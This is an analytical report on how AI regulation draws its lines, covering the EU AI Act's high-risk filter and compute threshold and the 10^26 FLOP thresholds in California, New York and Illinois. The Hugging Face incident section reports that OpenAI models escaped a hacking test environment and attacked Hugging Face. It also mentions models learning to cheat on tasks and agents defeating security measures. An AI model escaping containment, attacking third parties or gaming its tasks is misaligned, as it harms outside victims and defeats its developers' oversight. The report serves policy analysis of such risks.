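Article 6(3), usually called the filter, lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data or spotting duplicates. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as by polishing a drafted letter. It may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing and searching files.

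All four conditions assume that the system has no real influence on the decision. The European Commission reads them narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can pass, but software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably cannot. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant law can pass, but not if it recommends an outcome in the case. The Commission's instructions are less clear about a tool that fits the wording of a condition but still sways decisions. They say that a provider need not assess risk separately once a condition applies, but also that providers must interpret the conditions in light of the rule against materially influencing the outcome.

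No system that profiles people can use the filter. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. This rule excludes the lender's scorecard, since it exists to evaluate a borrower's finances. The rule can also protect people other than the applicants. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations in a company's past hiring decisions. The tool might qualify for the exemption as a detector of patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

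Providers apply the filter to their own products, and no authority has to approve the result. Before selling the system, the provider must document its assessment and enter the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask to see the assessment later. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk duties, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

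### How the filter entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal automatically treated every system built for a listed use as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*. National governments thought this would catch trivial software, and the text the Council adopted in December 2022 exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Parliament's June 2023 version treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system harmless would have had to notify a national authority, which could object within three months.

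Business associations generally favoured a filter, reasonably arguing that employers, schools and banks use plenty of software that makes no decisions. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, led by the network European Digital Rights, asked the negotiators to restore the Commission's automatic rule. They argued that the filter let the company with the most to gain decide whether the law applied to it.

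Euractiv reported in October 2023 that Parliament's own legal service had also criticised the filter, in an opinion saying it left companies without legal certainty. When a member of the public requested the document, Parliament replied that its legal service had "not established a formal legal opinion" and that it had found only one informal document, according to the correspondence published as *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. Parliament's lead negotiators kept the filter despite the criticism. By 26 October the three institutions had agreed on the wording of Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

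The final text is closer to the Council's approach, because the exemption depends on how small a part the system plays in a decision. It dropped Parliament's three-month review, and providers now register an exempt system without waiting for an answer. This reduces scrutiny, though advance review might not have worked well, since several governments were later so slow to set up their national authorities that the EU gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The profiling rule was the main gain for critics of the filter. It probably matters more than the review would have, because it denies the exemption to most tools that score or rank individuals.

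### One hiring tool, four descriptions

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads CVs, and an employer uses it on 400 applications for one job. The table applies the Commission's draft guidelines to four versions of this example.

| What the tool does | The vendor's description | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Copies past jobs and qualifications into a table and flags exact duplicates | "CV data entry" | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
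| Does the same and scores each applicant's fit out of 100 | "Candidate matching" | High-risk, because it scores and profiles people |
| Gives the same score, with a contract term that a recruiter makes the final choice | "Decision support" | High-risk |
| Marks which of ten required skills each CV mentions, with no total | "Skills indexing" | Arguable |

A vendor that sells hiring software as "decision support" can't avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a recruiter at the end of the process. The Commission wrote that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, and *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) draws the same conclusion for employers.

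"Skills indexing" is a harder case. The employer can add up the marks in an ordinary spreadsheet, sort the applicants and read only the top 40 CVs. The other 360 applicants are excluded, much as they would have been with a score. The vendor would reply that its software only searches for words, a typical preparatory task, and that the customer did the ranking with a program that isn't AI. The Commission tries to prevent this kind of division by treating AI components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. But the spreadsheet is neither AI nor part of the vendor's product. An authority would do better to argue that the marks themselves sort people by their ability to do the job. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes a functional test that would also support the authority, based on whether the AI meaningfully shapes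 access to roles.

The vendor's own documents could settle the dispute. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If one brochure promises that recruiters will "see the best ten candidates first", the vendor will struggle to defend the word "indexing". The European Commission also wrote that a disclaimer ruling out high-risk uses is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. So a careful vendor has to use the modest description everywhere, even with customers who would pay more for a bolder one. This safeguard is stronger than it may seem, but it works only if someone checks the vendor's materials.

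The recruiter could also skip the specialist software and paste all 400 CVs into a general chatbot. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer might become responsible for a system it did not build. The chatbot's maker might also be responsible. If the maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose.

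### Who answers for a general-purpose model

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended use and had no category for a model that could both write poems and screen job applicants. The Council's December 2022 text would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use in high-risk ways, with the details left to later legislation. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

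OpenAI had already objected to the direction of the debate in a seven-page paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022. Billy Perrigo reported this in TIME in June 2023, using documents that the Commission released under freedom of information rules. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of its language model, while accepting that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. Parliament's final version did not contain that amendment. Lobbying may have been the reason, but Parliament could also have left it out because it would have covered a great many harmless uses.

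According to TIME, Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose models. They were right that a developer can't foresee every use of its model, and that an employer that uses a model in hiring knows far more about the job and the applicants. But an employer with 50 staff can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, come from the model whichever customer uses it. Putting the duties on deployers would also have benefited the three companies financially, since they sell models to thousands of deployers.

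Parliament's June 2023 text extended the obligations of companies that use high-risk systems and added separate rules for developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. Developers of generative models would have to disclose that content was AI-generated, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data (Mayer Brown, 2023).

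In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to govern applications of AI, while developers followed codes of conduct and published basic information about their models, at first without sanctions. Two young European developers had an obvious interest in this. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was an adviser to Mistral in Paris and a shareholder in it, campaigned publicly against the rules. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, also lobbied against them and had the German government's attention. The governments argued that heavy obligations would stop Europe from producing rivals to the American companies. That aim is legitimate public policy as well as a private interest, so it is hard to separate regulatory capture from industrial policy here. The argument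 looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 defined a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition in full. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

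A model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is difficult to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a developer might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP but train on poor data, and the model might perform no better than ones from two years earlier. The developer would have a good case, since the model's capabilities are far from the most advanced. But the developer has to produce the evidence, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

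When the negotiators made the deal, the Commission thought the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were outside it, so for the time being their governments got much of what they had wanted for the two companies. Google and Microsoft did less well. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that none of the others legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Where the others did impose duties, these mostly fell on deployers, purchasers and platforms, roughly the arrangement Google and Microsoft had sought in Brussels.

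### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would instead delay the duties until some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date after which they would apply regardless.

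Governments accepted the delay but wanted a fixed date instead of a moving one. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which compiles their views, Denmark supported definitive deadlines, and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Finland opposed additions, such as new banned practices, that might hold up the law until the original deadline had almost arrived. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal expected in late April slipped anyway because of disagreements over the list of regulated products.

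*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and late national authorities, and there is good evidence that the standards were late. The standards bodies missed a second deadline in August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

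The delay also affects older products. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares buyers from replacing equipment that was lawful when they chose it. But it also gives the vendor of a crude hiring tool a reason not to improve it, because a serious improvement would trigger all the new duties. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

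The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under the filter, arguing that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that it would reduce accountability and encourage companies to claim the exemption without good reason. Parliament and the Council shortened the form but kept the registration duty, citing market surveillance and public accountability. Providers must also still document their assessment and give it to authorities on request. Registration was probably the most important thing the critics saved, because without it outsiders would have had no way of knowing which companies had used the filter.

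Company size now matters more under the Act. The Act already had lighter procedures for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees. The Commission proposed extending several of them to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750, and legislators agreed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both groups get simpler documentation and priority access to regulators' supervised test programmes. A simplified quality management system, previously only for the smallest firms, is now available to all small and medium-sized ones. Legislators wanted to soften the jump in obligations when a firm outgrows the smaller category, but the new rules mostly move that jump to 750 employees. They also have the weakness that Bommasani and colleagues saw in any headcount rule, since a vendor with 300 staff can screen millions of job applicants.

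Legislators admitted in the regulation's recitals that, for AI in products, the old definition of "safety component" risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features for convenience or efficiency. A feature still counts, however, if its failure would endanger someone. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

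None of this changed the eight areas or the four conditions in the filter. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only given itself more time. Civil society groups, which had attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of rights, complained instead that people would wait longer for protection. Both complaints are fair, because a delay does not narrow a definition that is too wide or close the gaps in it.

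### Too wide and too narrow

Some evidence suggests that the high-risk category is at least hard to apply. In early 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a Munich organisation that promotes AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The Commission had expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The institute worked from drafts of the Act that lacked the final filter, its sample was not random, and its members have an interest in lighter rules, so the 18% is not a good estimate of the share today. The undecided 40% is more worrying, because a company in that group must either comply with rules that may not apply to it or risk a fine, and large companies can afford better advice on which to choose. The Commission's guidelines should reduce the number of undecided cases, but they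 were still a draft three months before the original deadline.

The threshold for general-purpose models covers some outdated models and misses some capable ones. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, many of them no longer close to the most advanced, whereas the Commission had one or two in mind at the end of 2023. Epoch estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones when it appeared in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer of an outdated model can use the rebuttal, but the Commission has to find and designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

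Developers also supply the compute figures. In November 2026, the Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depended on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

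Nobody has measured how many harmful systems the filter exempts. Providers do not have to classify their systems under Article 6 until December 2027, so there are no official counts of exempted systems and no fines for misusing the exemption. The registration entries that the Commission proposed to abolish should provide the first count.

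## The 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois

The American counterpart to the EU's compute threshold is a few weeks older and ten times higher. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government when they were training powerful general models, and to share their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department could write a fuller technical definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

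Biden's officials did not explain the number in the order. The most likely reason for choosing it is that no publicly known model had reached it. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, the strongest public model of the time, took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26 exempted every product already on sale but would cover the next generation while developers were still training it. The choice also rested on a belief, later stated by the California legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), that progress in AI comes mostly from "scaling", so the frontier models at any moment are generally the ones that take the most computation to train.

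President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then a California senator had already copied its number.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. He borrowed the 10^26 figure and the unusual phrase about integers. His first version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have let the law keep up with more efficient training, but it was somewhat vague. Later drafts dropped it and added a cost test, and the final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

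A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Above that price, the compute line decides who is covered, and below it, the dollar line does. If that price halves, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, and a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The effective compute line therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, even if the models just under it are as dangerous as before.

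The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training, the ability to shut the model down, and a yearly independent audit. According to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, they would also have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed the definition by regulation.

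Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, citing its scope. He wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. So he thought the definition was both too narrow and too broad. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley.

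Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California report on frontier AI, advised legislators to make sure that someone could update the figures and, if necessary, replace the metric. They did not recommend a particular number.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. He expanded the bill in July 2025, and his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a way to carry out the working group's advice. The definition that decided who was covered therefore entered the bill after the Senate had voted.

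The July text covered a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the state's Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation, but had to prefer definitions that a company could apply before training and that outsiders could verify. The Attorney General could not include poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, without a new law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then added a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, to avoid burdening startups.

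On 5 September Wiener amended the bill again, and the committee held a hearing six days later. Committee staff listed the ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

| | Summer 2025 drafts | September 2025 text, later enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exceed 10^26 operations | One model, after which the developer's other general models count too | Each model separately |
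| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million, for the main duties |
| Who can change the definitions | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | Causing death, injury or damage to property | Causing death or injury |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |

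Legislators broadened the definition of a "catastrophic" risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and they kept the alternative test of $1 billion in damage. But a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, whereas the July text had also included helping a person with one.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, AI safety organisations and the University of California supported it, as did one company it would regulate, Claude developer Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff warned that some groups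 might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared late the previous week.

The supporters had a reasonable case for a narrow bill, and Wiener had already lost a broad one. Anthropic argued in its letter that smaller companies are less likely to build the most powerful models and shouldn't carry unnecessary burdens. It also thought the bill would make the leading laboratories' existing practices standard, so that none of them could save money by quietly dropping its safety testing. Developers above the compute line but below the revenue line still had to report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each model and tell the truth about its risks. The legislature also acknowledged in the law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risk and may then need further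 legislation.

It is less clear who wanted the higher revenue line. The staff listed it under opposition concerns, but in the same document the three trade associations opposed having any revenue line. They wanted the bill's requirements to depend on the model's risk rather than the company's size, and they cited DeepSeek and the working group's warning against thresholds based on the developer. The argument is sound, but it also suited them, since their larger members would rather not face duties that smaller rivals escape. Startups and their investors had the opposite interest. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying weakened the law. The committee's list is good evidence for that, though it doesn't show which lobbyist got which change.

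The change to the compute definition, shown in the first row of the table, attracted much less attention than the revenue line but probably mattered more. A company with $20 billion in revenue might have trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a newer, better one with 8 × 10^25. The July text required it to report incidents involving both models, while the September text requires this only for the older model and merely encourages it for the newer one.

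In one passage, the committee's staff wrongly described FLOP as operations *per second*, which measures how fast a computer runs, not how much computation went into a model. But they recognized the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient. Their answer was the Department of Technology's yearly report, due from 1 January 2027, which can recommend definitions based on capability. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, even though his complaint about smaller models applied to it at least as well as to the one he had vetoed. The new law required much less of companies, so covering a model unnecessarily would burden its developer less.

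### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its threshold was 10^26 operations and, like SB 1047's, a training cost above $100 million. The bill was tougher than California's SB 53 in several respects. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it included no process for reviewing its definitions.

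Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it, and the March 2026 amendments brought its scope close to that of California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Copying another state's definition addresses companies' long-standing complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but it also copies any mistake in that definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws bind only the companies that develop models, whereas SB 1047 would have also covered computing providers and auditors.

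Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also uses the 10^26 figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

The same report shows how few people have this expertise. Cuéllar, who had co-led the governor's working group, helped write the report and then joined Anthropic. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor, Michael Chen, now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. None of this shows that anyone skewed a definition, and a state that refused to hire anyone companies would want to employ would probably get worse definitions.

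### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack and had already gone to the police, without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing how well they could exploit vulnerable programs, and they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's late-August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses models that had learned to cheat on their tasks, difficult tasks that offered no safe way to stop, and the coverage of the company's safeguards during internal testing.

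SB 53 had taken effect at the start of the year, and it lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer" as a danger. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident, and Wiener has called that a mistake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that relying on the 10^26 compute line alone had left the incident outside the rules.

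If the models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they were not "frontier models" under SB 53, and OpenAI had no duty to report what they did or to apply its published safety framework to them. Outsiders can't easily check whether the models fell below that line, since the laboratories generally keep their training compute secret.

Even if the models had been above the line, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if it was a "critical safety incident". That term has four branches. Two require death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that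 a hacking test is such a test. The state could have replied that OpenAI had asked the models to attack a practice target, not to escape. The state would have had the better argument on that point, but it would still have had to show that the escape involved deception.

The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the incident. It counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and cleaning up after a breach costs money. Once a developer had trained one model above 10^26, the draft applied to all its general models, so the size of these particular models would have mattered only if OpenAI had never trained a model that large. The Attorney General's lost power matters less here, because the first new definition was not due until 2027.

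The older bill, SB 1047, would not obviously have done better. It used the same 10^26 threshold, applied it to each model separately, and added a cost test, so a model too small for SB 53 would also have been too small for SB 1047, unless the board had already changed the definition. However, the duties SB 1047 would have imposed, such as a working shutdown procedure, were much closer to what the incident required.

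OpenAI disclosed the attack within days of Hugging Face's announcement and later published a technical report, so the gap in the law did not keep the attack secret this time. A company whose models had attacked a less observant victim would have had more reason to keep quiet and no legal duty to disclose the attack.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent gain in capability. He still considers computation essential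 to AI research, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

The figure appears comparable to the one in the law. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's count also includes this later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, were above the line. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, but most of its new products fall outside the law's requirements for individual models.

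When Anthropic wrote its September 2025 letter praising SB 53 for governing powerful systems built by developers "like Anthropic", it knew its own training figures, which the legislators did not. Its later conduct counts against the suspicion that it endorsed a line it expected to stay under. It had called 10^26 a starting point even then, and since June 2026 it has asked for a line of 10^25, which by its own estimate would probably affect it more than most other developers. It also disclosed a competitive secret to make the case. Still, legislators argued about the definition for a year and a half without the most useful fact about it, which only the companies could have supplied.

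In an October 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment warned that the threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. It added that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models below the threshold, and described the yearly review as the law's way of addressing this (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

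### How quickly the line goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the efficiency of training algorithms improves about sixfold a year. This means that reaching a given score on capability tests takes a sixth as much computation each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

C(t) = 10^26 × 6^(−t)

After one year that is about 1.7 × 10^25. It falls below 10^25 after about 15 months, since 6^t = 10 gives t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table also gives a rate half as high.

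| Time elapsed | Compute needed, at 6× a year | Compute needed, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Falls below 10^25 after | 15 months | 25 months |

How much the calculation matters depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that only wants to cover whoever is in the lead may not mind if last year's capability gets cheaper, provided the leaders keep spending more, though Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they don't always do so. SB 53, however, defines its danger in absolute terms, as help with a weapon or an attack that could kill more than 50 people. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could give that help in 2025, an equally dangerous model might need far fewer in 2027.

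California's review process is slow by comparison. The Department of Technology's first report is due 15 months after Newsom signed the law, about when the compute needed for the same capability would fall below 10^25 at the sixfold rate. The legislature must then pass a bill to change the threshold. A normal bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, when the same capability would need about 1.8 × 10^24, or one fifty-sixth of the original compute. Legislators can act sooner by not waiting for the report and by passing a bill with a two-thirds vote, which lets it take effect at once. An agency with the Attorney General's former power could also move faster, but it would have to lower the threshold again every year or so, because a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of the decline.

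### Too many models above the line

A lower line has the drawback of covering many more models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 general models will have exceeded 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. The number added grows each year because computing gets cheaper and more companies can afford large runs. Many of these models will be unremarkable by then. For example, a bank or a phone company might train a model in 2028 that is no better than a product from 2025.

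Anthropic's figures give some reason to think the forecast is too high. Forecasters have to rely on outside estimates of compute, and the estimates for Anthropic were too high. If other developers have also used less compute than outsiders assumed, fewer models are above either line. The revenue test exempts some of the rest from the heavier duties. Neither point helps with a problem the EU's threshold already has, which is that it covers mediocre models and misses some excellent ones.

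The harm of covering a developer needlessly depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53, such a developer must publish a report, but it can use the model documentation it probably writes anyway. That burden is small enough that it would justify a considerably lower line than 10^26. A lower line would be harder to justify if the duties grew, as they may in California. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued in September, cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. The same month, he signed two laws to set up a system of independent AI auditors, a year after legislators had deleted the audit requirement from SB 53.

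In November the state published the resulting recommendations, which include mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would abandon the threshold, and even a three-person startup with a model that sorts recipes would need outside testers. The legislature will presumably want a line somewhere, and because these duties are much heavier than a transparency report, companies will have much more reason to fight over where it goes. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats the proposals as evidence that legislators can still act in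 time, though for now they remain recommendations.

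## Anthropic's 2026 draft bill and the rival federal texts

Members of Congress have been arguing over the same line as the states, and Anthropic, a company that the law would regulate, wrote a whole bill. Banks have supplied statutory wording too, but Anthropic first published a policy document setting out what it wanted. Readers can compare that June 2026 document with the text Anthropic was circulating on Capitol Hill by October.

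### Whom the June framework covers

Anthropic (2026) wrote its Advanced AI Framework mainly for the federal government. The framework would bind a "covered developer", defined as one that builds models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

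Anthropic's spending test would close a gap in California's SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue. The revenue test is vaguer. A company that sells access to a chatbot knows what it earns from AI, but a software company that adds an assistant to an existing subscription could attribute most of the price to AI or almost none of it. The company would make that judgement itself, at least at first.

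Most of the duties apply to "covered models", which the framework never defines beyond describing them as models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. It doesn't settle whether a developer with one model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a newer, better one trained with 8 × 10^24 must commission an outside evaluation of the newer one. In September 2025, California's legislators replaced a rule covering all of a large developer's general models with one that counts each model separately. Anthropic chose the broader approach for the six-monthly risk reports, which would cover every model a developer offers to customers.

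Anthropic accepted that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that a capability threshold may then make more sense. It wanted a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, but left open whether the agency could change them without Congress.

The framework's definitions of danger come mostly from California's SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader, because it would include theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but its test for loss of control is the same. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations might well have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later, but OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report the attack.

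### The two House texts

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. In return, the draft offered stricter auditing than any state required. Illinois legislators had just passed a bill requiring independent audits, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the House draft as a dramatic expansion of that idea.

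Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the auditors would have judged both whether a developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation and industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime". A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford one such fine, so the audits would probably have been the more serious burden.

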